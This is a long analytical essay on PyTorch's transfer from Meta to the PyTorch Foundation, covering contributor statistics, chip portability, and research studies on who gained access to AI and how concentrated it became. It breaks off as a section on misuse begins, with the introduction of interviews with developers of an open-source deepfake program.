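A chip maker that wants PyTorch to run well on its processors has to write its own version of PyTorch's basic array operations. It must also connect them to the part of PyTorch that sends each operation to the right chip, and write code to manage the chip's memory. This work has little value outside PyTorch. If Meta later dropped support for the chip, the licence would still let the chip maker copy and change PyTorch, but customers who installed the official version would no longer get the code that connects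 it to the chip.

This is the hold-up problem. The two sides cannot write a contract that covers every future dispute, so the side without the power to settle disputes invests less at the start. A company that only uses PyTorch, such as an app developer, is safer because it depends on commands that all users share and that Meta was unlikely to change much, and the licence guarantees that it can keep using them.

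Yue and Nagle therefore expected contributions from outside companies to rise after the transfer, mainly among chip makers. They also expected Meta to contribute less, because it would gain less influence from its spending.

### Contributions before and after the transfer

Yue and Nagle collected the commits to PyTorch's repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. A commit is a set of code changes that one person submits together. The 4,138 contributors included 1,402 from Meta and 569 from outside companies, of whom 265 worked for chip makers. Another 145 came from universities, and the remaining 2,022 had no known employer. Yue and Nagle identified employers from email addresses and from profiles on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and they checked by hand everyone with more than 100 commits.

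They recorded whether each person made at least one commit in each month. Interest in AI was already growing, so simply comparing the months before and after the transfer would be misleading. They instead used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under study.

Yue and Nagle first compared outside companies' contributors with people who had no known company employer. In an average month before the transition, 11.2% of the outside companies' contributors were active. In the year after the announcement, 15.0% were, a rise of 3.9 percentage points. The comparison group's figure rose by 0.8 points, so the difference is 3.1 points. This is the effect of the transfer only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the transfer did not itself encourage people in the comparison group. Yue and Nagle think it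 probably did encourage them, in which case 3.1 points is too low.

The percentages below follow from the coefficients in their regressions.

| Share of contributors active in an average month | Before (April 2020 to March 2022) | Transition (April to September 2022) | After (October 2022 to September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known company employer | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
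| Chip makers only | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Users only (app developers and cloud providers) | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |

Yue and Nagle report that outside companies' participation rose by about 25%. They divided the increase by the later level. Measured from the starting level, as growth usually is, the rise is about 35%. The evidence for a lasting rise among outside companies as a whole is weak because the 3.1-point difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced it. Only the rise during the transition period was significant.

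The result for chip makers is much stronger. The share of their contributors who were active in a given month doubled, and the 9.4-point difference from the comparison group is far too large to be easily explained by chance. The draft reports the chip makers' increase as 47.1%, but its own coefficients imply a doubling. Users became slightly less active, though this could be due to chance.

Meta's participation jumped during the transition and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. Many of its regular contributors made their last commit shortly before the announcement. Whether the company ended up doing less than before depends on the comparison period. Relative to people with no company employer, its participation fell by 0.5 points compared with the previous two years, which is not significant, and by 1.4 points compared with the previous year alone, which is. Nagle (2024), an earlier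 abstract of the same research, called Meta's decrease "significant", while the 2025 draft calls it "small". Neither version can establish that the transfer caused the decrease, because Meta chose when to give up control and may already have planned to spend less.

Meta's employees have written about 70% of all commits to PyTorch, so even a small decline in their contributions matters. Overall participation rose very little after the transfer. Yue and Nagle concluded that sharing control moves the incentive to invest from the original owner to others, and that it may not increase the total.

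### The comparison with TensorFlow

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the transfer, and that alone might have led chip makers to put more engineers on AI software. To test this, Yue and Nagle added TensorFlow, Google's competing framework, which was not transferred. Their combined sample had 964 contributors from 72 outside companies and excluded the 29 people who had worked on both frameworks.

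On PyTorch, the share of chip makers' contributors who were active rose by 9.7 points while the share for users fell by 1.9, a relative gain of 11.6 points for chip makers. On TensorFlow, both shares fell, by 3.5 points for chip makers and 5.3 for users, a relative gain of only 1.8 points for chip makers. The 9.8-point difference between the two frameworks is statistically significant. A general rush into AI cannot easily explain it, because that would have affected both frameworks.

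Chip makers may still have moved work from TensorFlow to PyTorch. Yue and Nagle doubt it, because few individuals contributed to both and users left TensorFlow without doing more on PyTorch. But a company can shift its spending by assigning different engineers to the new project. Chip makers also had reason to follow their customers to PyTorch, regardless of who governed it.

### Whether hold-up explains the result

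After the transfer, NVIDIA's contributions fell, while those of every other chip maker in the data rose. NVIDIA had worked on PyTorch for years, and its graphics chips were the only ones with full official support until March 2021, when AMD's gained trial support. Yue and Nagle suggest that NVIDIA already had enough influence not to fear Meta, and that the new board diluted that influence. They devised this explanation after seeing the result and present it as speculation.

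They also considered whether chip makers were just doing work that Meta had abandoned. They divided the code into 158 areas and compared the six months before the transition with the six months after the announcement. Outside companies tended to do less in the areas where Meta did less, whereas companies filling gaps would have done more there.

Seats on the board do not explain the increase either. Intel and Apple were among the companies whose contributions rose most clearly, and neither had a seat during the study. According to the regression coefficients, participation rose by about 15 points among chip makers outside the founding board and about 5 among those on it, although the draft's text describes the second change as a decrease. Hold-up could still be the reason, since every chip maker benefits if Meta can no longer act alone. But companies without a vote could not be sure that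 the board would protect them, so something else may also have attracted them.

Results from PyTorch's main repository, the only one over which the Linux Foundation took technical control, are harder to reconcile with the hold-up explanation. When Yue and Nagle limited the comparison to that repository, the effect fell from 9.8 points to 6.3 and barely passed the loosest usual test of significance. The effect on the number of commits was not significant. They describe the results as equivalent and argue that outsiders responded to the public impression of shared control. Some of the chip makers' work did happen in other repositories. Almost all of Google's commits, for example, went to one that connects PyTorch to Google's own chips.

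The study also covers only one project for one year after the announcement, and it is a working draft with unfinished passages. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub. The authors state that neither had a role in the research, and the finding of almost no net gain is not good publicity for the foundation.

More fundamentally, commits measure work, not power. The number of active contributors can be a poor guide even to the amount of work. Intel's 83 contributors made 1,058 commits to PyTorch, while 22 from Quansight, a much smaller engineering firm, made 3,703. Neither count measures who can block a change or decide which chips PyTorch will support. Chip makers worked more on PyTorch after Meta shared control, as the hold-up theory predicts, but the data cannot establish that they gained much control over it.

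### Rivals working on the same code

Interviews can reveal more than commit counts about how companies deal with a powerful owner. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) combines commit records with ten interviews. It covers TensorFlow, PyTorch up to the transfer, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and adapting trained models. "Co-opetition" is the field's word for cooperation between competitors.

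In all three projects, the owner's staff wrote about 80% of the commits and outside companies wrote about 20%. Yue and Nagle also found that Meta's staff made 80% of the PyTorch commits by employees of known companies, over a period that extends past the transfer.

Osborne and colleagues distinguished collaborations that served a company's strategy from those that did not, and both from paid contracts. The work included tuning a framework for a particular chip, adding a company's model to a library, and fixing bugs. Companies competing for the same customers could cooperate on all of it.

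The owner still had more power than its collaborators. It could change the licence on its own, and it decided how much to involve outsiders. Some owners controlled development too tightly, and others handed over too much of the work. But outsiders could threaten to develop their own copy of the code. Earlier research reviewed by Osborne and colleagues found that this threat encourages a dominant company to keep other contributors satisfied.

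A foundation does not necessarily end such dominance. In OpenStack, a cloud-computing project with its own foundation, about 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits. IBM continued to dominate the Eclipse programming tools long after it set up a foundation for them.

To find out why companies give projects away, Osborne examined 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation between 2018 and 2022, including PyTorch. He read proposals and announcements, sent out a questionnaire, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. He classified the motives as social, economic or technological, and separated those of companies from those of individual employees. In his account, companies share control partly to achieve other goals, such as attracting outside contributors, cutting development costs and influencing industry standards.

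Individual motives were often more ordinary. Of the 16 maintainers who answered the questionnaire, six said developers had pushed for the donation from below, and about 14 said the foundation's support services, such as help with publicity, were important to them. The maintainer of Ludwig donated his project so it would survive a company reorganisation and his own departure. Maintainers of Kedro wanted to use chat programs that their employer restricted. Others hoped for a better reputation or job prospects, or wanted to give back to a community whose software they used.

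None of the maintainers who answered worked on PyTorch, so the questionnaire cannot explain Meta's decision. Osborne disclosed that he was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation, and his contacts there probably made people more willing to take part. Yue and Nagle guess that Meta wanted sole control while nobody knew how AI would make money, and valued control less than outside investment once the business became clearer.

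Osborne also distinguishes several things companies mean when they claim to "democratise" AI, including wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits and shared governance. Releasing PyTorch had already widened its use and participation in its development. The 2022 transfer concerned governance and did nothing to share profits.

### Who governs PyTorch now

The PyTorch Foundation had 33 member organisations by February 2026, according to PyTorch Foundation (2026). Mark Collier, who had helped found OpenStack, became executive director that month and shares responsibility for the foundation's direction with the governing board. His predecessor, Matt White, became chief technology officer.

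The board had grown well beyond the six founding companies. Intel, IBM, Hugging Face and Huawei joined in 2023, and the PyTorch Foundation's *Governing Board* also lists a representative of Arm, which designs processors. Board members vote on strategy and, according to Osborne, get early access to new features. The foundation later announced that Carnegie Mellon University, Monash University and a government agency were among the organisations that became members after December 2025, though members do not necessarily get a seat on the board.

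A separate Technical Advisory Council coordinates work across the foundation's projects. Its chair comes from Lightning AI, a company that builds tools on PyTorch. Five working groups cover security, specialised AI chips, automated testing, cloud services and related projects. The foundation still separates business management from the developers' technical decisions.

It also hosts more projects than before. In February 2026 it hosted PyTorch; vLLM, which runs trained language models efficiently; and DeepSpeed and Ray, which spread work over many machines. By December, according to Simpson (2026) in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, it had added Helion, a language for writing fast routines for AI chips, and Safetensors, a file format for model weights.

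Meta has thus shared formal control with other organisations, most of them companies with products to sell. People who only download PyTorch gained no vote. Large companies also have influence beyond voting. The foundation acknowledges that it could not sustain its automated testing without engineers, hardware and expertise from members and partners, and names Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors. A product director at Meta's AI laboratory is still one of PyTorch's core maintainers.

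### Moving code from one chip to another

A framework's dependence on particular chips can restrict its users even if nobody abuses a position on the board. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured this dependence for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer framework from Google. It compared NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs) with tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for neural networks.

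They tested individual functions, the building blocks of AI programs, because one failure in a complete program would have hidden any problems further on. They ranked each framework's functions by how often they appeared in a large collection of public Python code. They took the 20 most common, added random ones from every level of popularity, and dropped those they could not test. This left 63 functions for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. Where possible, they adapted the frameworks' own tests and forced each one to run entirely on the chip being tested. They counted a function as a complete failure if it would not run, and as a partial failure if only some of its tests ran.

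| Framework | Complete or partial failures on the GPU | Complete or partial failures on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions timed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

PyTorch had the largest gap between the GPU and the TPU. Of the 63 functions tested, 28 failed at least partly on the TPU. All 43 functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips ran more slowly on the TPU, and 35 took more than ten times as long. In the worst case, a function that finds the sorted order of an array took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Popular functions were no more reliable on the TPU, where 46% of the most-used PyTorch functions failed, compared with none on the GPU.

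Google makes both JAX and the TPU, and JAX's developers wrote it from the start for the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs. PyTorch added support for that compiler later, in a separate library. Failures most often occurred because nobody had written a version of the operation for the chip. In PyTorch, unsupported number formats caused more than 30% of the failures. PyTorch had the same failure rate on NVIDIA's A100 as on the older T4.

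The slowdowns probably exaggerate what a researcher training a model would have seen. Each test was so short that the fixed time needed to prepare a program and move data to the chip weighed heavily in the result. It would matter much less in a training run that lasts for days. The failures are harder to dismiss, though 63 functions is a small sample, and a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Mince and colleagues also tested no AMD or Intel chips. They did not determine what caused each gap, partly because some of NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed.

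The experiment used PyTorch 1.12, which Meta released in June 2022, three months before the transfer. It therefore tested the framework that chip makers faced under Meta's control, and could not test whether shared control made PyTorch more portable.

### Free code on one maker's chips

Chip companies have since put considerable work into running PyTorch on their own hardware. Amazon's TorchNeuron connects it to the company's Trainium chips, and Google is working on a similar project for its TPUs called TorchTPU, according to ITPro's *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*. Amazon claims that developers need to change only one setting, and that a model it trained on both Trainium and a conventional chip learned equally well on each. Cartesia, a voice AI company, said it made minimal changes to its code, but it still writes specialised routines for the operations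 that matter most for speed. Amazon tested whether the model learned correctly, which does not settle whether Trainium is as fast or as cheap as the alternatives, and Amazon has an interest in the answer.

AMD and Intel have agreed to put their PyTorch improvements for central processors into one open library, oneDNN, according to IT-Online's *AMD and Intel collaborate to simplify AI development on x86 systems* (2026). AMD had maintained its own version. The two companies compete directly, but both lose if developers find their processors awkward to use. The agreement does not cover GPUs, where most large-scale training takes place. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Intel will work together to create a single PyTorch code* adds that AMD joined the foundation behind oneDNN as a steering member, for $20,000 a year, which gives it influence over the foundation's future.

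These efforts address a problem that an open licence cannot solve. Anyone may copy PyTorch and develop it without Meta or the PyTorch Foundation, but the copy still runs best on the chips engineers have tuned it for. A user who wants to leave NVIDIA needs another chip that supports the same operations well. Mince and colleagues counted 2,898 functions and classes in PyTorch, and someone has to keep the important ones working as the framework changes. Amazon, Google, AMD and Intel can afford that work, but a university laboratory with an unusual chip probably cannot.

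Better support for several makers' chips would give users more bargaining power, since they could switch suppliers without rewriting their programs. They would still need money to buy or rent the hardware, and each chip maker would still largely decide how well PyTorch runs on its own products. Collier (2026), in *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, warns that a framework can favour one kind of hardware even if nobody intends it, because the fastest code, the best documentation and most of the developers' attention go to that hardware. He calls this "accidental lock-in". A framework can therefore work properly on only one company's chips even if its board treats rival chip makers equally in every vote.

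## Records, downloads and interviews: who gained access

Researchers adopted PyTorch widely despite its dependence on particular chips. In June 2022, 62% of the publicly available code for research papers used PyTorch, 7% used TensorFlow and 1% used JAX. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took these figures from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the code behind papers. In 2016, several frameworks had large shares, including Torch, Theano, MXNet and TensorFlow. The count leaves out companies' private code, and Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought it understated the use of JAX, which Google's DeepMind had publicly adopted.

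A free tool may be popular because researchers switched to it from other tools, rather than because it brought in new people. Interviews can help show which happened.

### What shared tools changed for researchers

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They also searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, for the names of software libraries. Mentions of each library rose and fell as one replaced another, and the peaks grew higher over time, so the field was settling on fewer tools. The count is rough because it includes authors called Moses as well as the translation toolkit of that name, and it misses papers that spell Hugging Face as two words.

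The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Researchers remembered writing new code for every project or relying on software from their own group. One said their team used to spend about 90% of its time rebuilding methods from other people's papers. That work shrank once authors began to publish code written in a shared framework.

Newcomers also became productive sooner. One interviewee said new students used to need six months before they could do useful work and now needed a few weeks. Others described students who matched the best published results within an hour of starting on a problem. They also described students with no background in computer science who built language applications by writing instructions to a trained model. This last example is due more to trained models than to frameworks, and the interviews do not separate the two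 effects.

The interviews are good evidence that free tools made research easier for people who were already able to do it. Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers, the academics all worked at research-intensive universities, and only one of the 26 worked outside the United States. A student at a small college in a poor country may have gained more than these researchers did, or gained little for lack of a GPU.

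The interviewees also described drawbacks, including what Gururaja and colleagues call a "software lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because popular software makes it easy to use. A widely used tool makes projects that suit it easier, which leaves every other project harder by comparison. Several researchers disliked Python, for example, but used it anyway because the well-supported tools were written in it.

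Shared code can also spread mistakes. One researcher had used a common evaluation program whose undocumented assumption about the data format greatly inflated scores on a well-known dataset. Another had found many bugs in PyTorch and Hugging Face's software but still assumed libraries were usually correct. On balance, most thought shared tools had made results easier to reproduce.

Researchers later converged on the same trained models too. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the archive cited the paper on BERT, a language model whose weights Google had published. No other paper had been cited by more than 27% of the archive's papers in a single year. Many papers cite BERT without using it, but the figure fits the interviewees' accounts of colleagues who worked only with BERT.

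### Tools that favour one kind of AI

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) examines open software in machine learning more generally. According to a summary by Langenkamp and his supervisor, Hadfield-Menell, the research drew on interviews with 23 participants. All 23 used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and considered open tools crucial to their work. Because the interviews covered only practitioners, they don't show how many people still found the field closed to them.

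The first of the three effects they described was standardisation. TensorFlow originally required users to lay out a whole computation in advance, which beginners found hard. Some moved to PyTorch for that reason, and TensorFlow 2.0 then adopted a similar style. Beginners now work in much the same way in either framework.

The tools also made experiments quicker and some designs easier to think of. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of the Tree-LSTM, a network whose shape changes with the grammatical structure of each sentence. They credit Torch's programming style, in which the computation follows the user's code line by line, with making such designs conceivable. Determined programmers could probably have built one with other tools, but fewer people would have tried.

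The third effect was a community in which users could become contributors. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell came across several major contributors who had started as users and were later hired by the sponsoring organisation, so the open framework gave these contributors access to a career as well as to software.

But the tools opened up one kind of AI much more than others. PyTorch is for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell compared it with FastDownward, the most popular open tool for automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. They found FastDownward awkward to install, and they had to consult its own forum for most of the errors they looked up. They also found more than 15,000 advertisements on the job site Indeed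 that mentioned deep learning, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning.

Deep learning may have deserved its lead. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it has some technical advantage, and that it is hard to say how far the alternatives would have come with the same engineering support. Either way, free frameworks drew people towards the kind of AI that benefits most from large amounts of compute.

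### Who published more after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (*The De-democratization of AI*, 2020) asked which organisations gained from the rise of deep learning. They collected 171,394 papers published at 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of these conferences cover AI: two general (AAAI and IJCAI), three on machine learning and data mining (NeurIPS, ICML and KDD), two on language (ACL and EMNLP) and three on computer vision (CVPR, ECCV and ICCV). The other 47 cover subjects such as algorithms, mobile computing and user interface design.

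Ahmed and Wahed start from the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs competed to recognise objects in photographs. AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won by a margin that surprised even specialists. Deep learning and the hardware it needed suddenly mattered far more in AI, but hardly at all in other parts of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used non-AI conferences to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without this change.

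They could not rely on difference-in-differences, because the two groups of conferences had not clearly been following parallel trends before 2012. They used a "generalized synthetic control", which constructs an artificial comparison for each AI conference. The model is

Y_it = δ_it·θ_it + β·x_it + λ_i·f_t + α_i + η_t + ε_it.

Y_it is the number of papers at conference i in year t with at least one author from a given group, such as large technology firms. δ_it is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, so θ_it is the effect of the shock. x_it is the total number of papers at the conference. f_t represents trends that many conferences share, and λ_i is how strongly conference i follows them. The remaining terms are a constant for each conference, a constant for each year and random noise. The method predicts what Y_it would be if δ_it were 0 and subtracts this prediction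 from the actual number.

The table gives the estimated average change in papers per AI conference per year. Universities appear by their place in the QS World University Rankings, except in the last column.

| Group | Full credit to every group on a paper | Credit divided among authors | US News ranking, full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 | +26.0 | n/a |
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 | n/a |
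| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 | +6.4 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 | −7.1* |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −4.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Large technology firms and the top 50 universities gained under every counting method, and universities ranked 201–300 lost under every method. (One passage in the paper gives their loss as 8 papers, but its table and introduction give 14.) The results for the other universities depend on the method. Ahmed and Wahed illustrate the difficulty with LeCun, who held posts at both Facebook and NYU. With full credit, each of his papers counts once for Facebook's group and once for NYU's. When credit is divided, each group gets a quarter of a paper for his part in a paper with one coauthor.

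Most of the firms' gain came from papers written with universities. Papers by firms alone rose by about 8 per conference per year, while joint papers with universities rose by about 41, of which 26 involved a top-50 university. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that firms supplied compute and data, and elite universities supplied trained scientists.

"Fewer papers" here means fewer than the model predicts for a conference of that size, so researchers could publish more AI papers than before and still fall behind. AI conferences grew enormously, and Ahmed and Wahed estimate that every 100 papers added to a conference came with about 13 more from universities ranked 201–300. A conference that grew by 500 papers would therefore have gained about 63 from those universities, or 49 after subtracting the loss of 14.

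Two checks support the timing. When Ahmed and Wahed tested 2009 as a false date for the shock, they found no significant effect over the next three years. They also found no significant effect for two software-engineering conferences, which deep learning had barely touched.

The cause is less clear. AlexNet's victory made compute more valuable, but it also convinced companies that AI would make money, which gave them other reasons to hire researchers and publish. Ahmed and Wahed cite a finding that large firms recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They infer a "compute divide" from the words in the papers, which indicate that large technology firms worked more on deep learning than either elite or other universities did. An advantage in compute could explain this difference, but so could an advantage in data or staff.

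For technology firms, the effect became much larger from 2016 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Torch, TensorFlow and other frameworks had been free to download for some time by 2016. Free frameworks evidently did not stop large firms from pulling ahead at the conferences, though they may have kept the gap from growing faster.

Between 2000 and 2019, Microsoft published 3,302 papers at leading AI conferences, more than the 3,173 published by all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in Ahmed and Wahed's lists combined. The 2012 shock had no measurable effect on the historically Black colleges, possibly because they already published so few papers.

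Paper counts can also understate a company's position. A firm that builds a leading model but keeps the method secret adds nothing to the total, and several of the language researchers complained that companies had become more secretive. A later study by Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) tried to measure advances instead of papers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the figure that 96% of recent AI advances came from industry. Any such percentage depends heavily on what counts as an advance.

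Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues from a review of earlier research that academic groups without industrial amounts of computing power can work on efficient methods, small models and applications, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its most advanced systems. Cloud companies sometimes give universities free computing time, but Marciniak warns that this may steer researchers towards topics that suit the donor's platform and leave them dependent on firms whose products they ought to examine.

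The language researchers disagreed about how serious the shortage of compute was. One feared that the field was creating "an upper class of AI", while others expected clever people to find cheaper methods. Researchers at large companies felt the shortage too, because projects grow to use whatever compute is available.

### Who makes the models people download

Downloads of trained models have become less concentrated than papers have. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face.

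Raw download counts are misleading because software often downloads models automatically. For example, the developers of vLLM, which runs language models, test it with a small model called OPT-125M, and each automated test can add a download without anyone wanting to use the model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. For their main results, they also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. That rule removes much of the automatic traffic, but also downloads by people who are happy with an old model.

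Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, became public. Thousands of people trained small add-on files that gave it a new artistic style or subject, which costs far less than training a model from the beginning. Developers outside the top twenty went from 20% of downloads to over 50%, and by 2025 the three American companies had a marginal share.

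| Share of downloads, by type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Individuals and online communities gained almost all of the share that companies lost, while universities' share stayed at about 9%. Public weights seem to have brought in hobbyists and independent developers without giving universities a larger role.

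Much of this independent work consists of adapting models that companies trained. In the final year, lmstudio-community, a group that converts other developers' models to run more efficiently, was the most downloaded developer, with 16.4% of downloads. One common technique, quantisation, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of the year's downloads. Facebook's own account, which had 4.6% of downloads over the whole period, was not among the top ten for the final year, although a converted version of Meta's Llama 3.2 was one of the ten most downloaded models. A download can thus be credited to a volunteer group even though a company paid for the training. Longpre and colleagues traced adapted models back to their origins for some of their results, including the declining share of the three American companies.

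Country shares have the same problem. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. But 57.6% of downloads were of models from individual users or international online groups, which the ranking does not assign to any country. Assigning them could easily erase China's 1.3-point lead. The rise of two Chinese developers is clearer, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together had about 14% of downloads.

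Their success may be reversing the earlier spread. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four competitors with equal shares. The index fell after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025.

Developers have also become less open about their training data. In 2022 and earlier, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data the public could obtain. The share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. By 2025, models whose developers published the weights but not the data had overtaken those that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires detailed information about the training data. The change may partly reflect who uploads models, since a volunteer who converts a file may not document where it came from.

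Model size also affects access. Between 2023 and 2025 the average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights to 20.8 billion, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users with powerful hardware therefore accounts for nearly all the growth, and the typical download is still small enough for an ordinary computer.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Download shares do not measure how good the models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months overall. The lag may be longer or shorter on particular tasks, such as cyber attacks. If the estimate is about right, people with suitable hardware can soon run a model close to the best that companies sell.

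In 2022, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell thought it 80% likely that none of the five largest language models of known size would be open source between 2023 and 2027. The public release of all trillion weights of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, makes that forecast look doubtful, unless "open source" also requires published training data.

Open models are used much less than closed ones, although the gap in quality is small. Closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, according to research by Nagle and Yue that Longpre and colleagues cite, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. Companies may be paying for convenience and support, or for closed models' four-month lead. Hugging Face's records are not enough to settle this, because they omit closed models and don't cover what happens after a download, when one copy may serve a million customers and another may never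 be used.

### How free tools and concentration can grow together

Interviewees described a field that became easier to enter, while the conference records show the strongest organisations pulling ahead. Both can be true, because a free framework removes only one of the costs of building AI.

Suppose that writing the software for a neural network from scratch costs $200,000 (all figures here are invented). A small project also needs $10,000 of compute and $90,000 for data and staff, while a leading model needs $60 million of compute and $40 million for data and staff. A free framework lowers the cost of the small project from $300,000 to $100,000, and that of the leading model from $100.2 million to $100 million. A university group with $150,000 can now afford the small project but still cannot afford the leading model.

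Real costs differ just as widely. Ahmed and Wahed report an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that surpassed DeepMind's earlier champion at the board game Go. They compare this with the $90 million annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world. Training AlphaGo Zero would have used more than a third of that budget.

A free tool can help both rich and poor laboratories without changing the ratio of their outputs. Economists often model production by multiplying inputs, each raised to a power. In a simple version, a laboratory's research output is A × C^a, where A is the quality of its tools, C is its compute, and a is how strongly extra compute increases output. If a is 0.5, a laboratory with 100 times as much compute as another produces 10 times as much research. A free framework that doubles A doubles the output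 of both, so the ratio stays at 10.

Whether that counts as wider access depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants a program to sort X-ray images benefits from the doubling regardless of what Google can do, but the ratio matters to a researcher competing for a place at a selective conference or a company trying to build the best model.

Some free tools could increase the ratio. FAIR's 2015 release included code for spreading training over several GPUs, which didn't help anyone with only one. If such tools raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.6, the richer laboratory's lead grows from 10 times to about 16 times. The release also made training faster on a single GPU, so its overall effect could have been to widen or narrow the gap.

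Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell object that formulas like this treat the inputs as independent. Frameworks depend on chips and on compilers, which translate a framework's operations into instructions for the chip. PyTorch works best on NVIDIA's chips, so A is not really the same for everyone.

Data and staff remain scarce too. Large firms have private datasets that others cannot train on, and can pay salaries that most universities cannot match. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expected data-handling tools to split along similar lines, with open tools for university-scale experiments and private ones for very large systems such as Tesla's self-driving cars. They thought this would help concentrate capabilities in a few firms. Marciniak notes that a company with more compute can build better models, attract more customers and spend the revenue on still more compute.

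### If Facebook had kept its code private

Ahmed and Wahed could estimate what would have happened without the 2012 shock because it affected only some conferences. No such comparison is possible for Torch and PyTorch, because anyone could download them from the day of their release and no group of AI researchers went without them. Gururaja and colleagues found that the number of people who publish at language conferences rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, with the number of first-time authors growing especially fast since the mid-2010s. Free frameworks arrived at about the same time, but so did better results, more jobs and more money.

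If FAIR had kept its Torch modules to itself, researchers in 2016 could still have used the rest of Torch, or Theano, MXNet or TensorFlow, for free. They would probably have ended up with another company's product. Adams and Khomh, in *The Diversity Crisis of Software Engineering for AI*, studied the 20 most popular machine-learning frameworks and found that companies drove the development of the leading ones, which were open source but optimised for particular cloud services.

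PyTorch's own contribution to access was therefore probably ease of use. Beginners could learn it more quickly, and its popularity pushed TensorFlow to become easier to use too. Chainer already worked in a similar way, so the change might have come without Facebook, though perhaps later and with fewer engineers working on it.

In 2021, three American companies supplied around half of the downloads of trained models on Hugging Face, and if one of them had withheld its weights, users would have had few good replacements. By 2025, anyone who could not get a model from Meta could use one from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

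## Experiments and interviews on misuse

Almost anyone who builds a harmful AI system, or a defence against one, uses a framework such as PyTorch, so a framework's effect on misuse is hard to isolate. An experiment would need a comparison group that works without the framework, but people who could not get PyTorch would download TensorFlow or JAX. Most researchers have instead tested trained models, which they can give to some people and withhold from others. For tools, the closest evidence comes from interviews with people who maintain a program that is easy to abuse.

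### Contributors to an open deepfake program

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced one person's likeness with another's. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) cite a 2019 study that found that 96% of online deepfakes were pornography made without consent. They interviewed 11 people who developed, supported or used an open-source program for making deepfakes. The program grew out of a face-swapping algorithm that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit.

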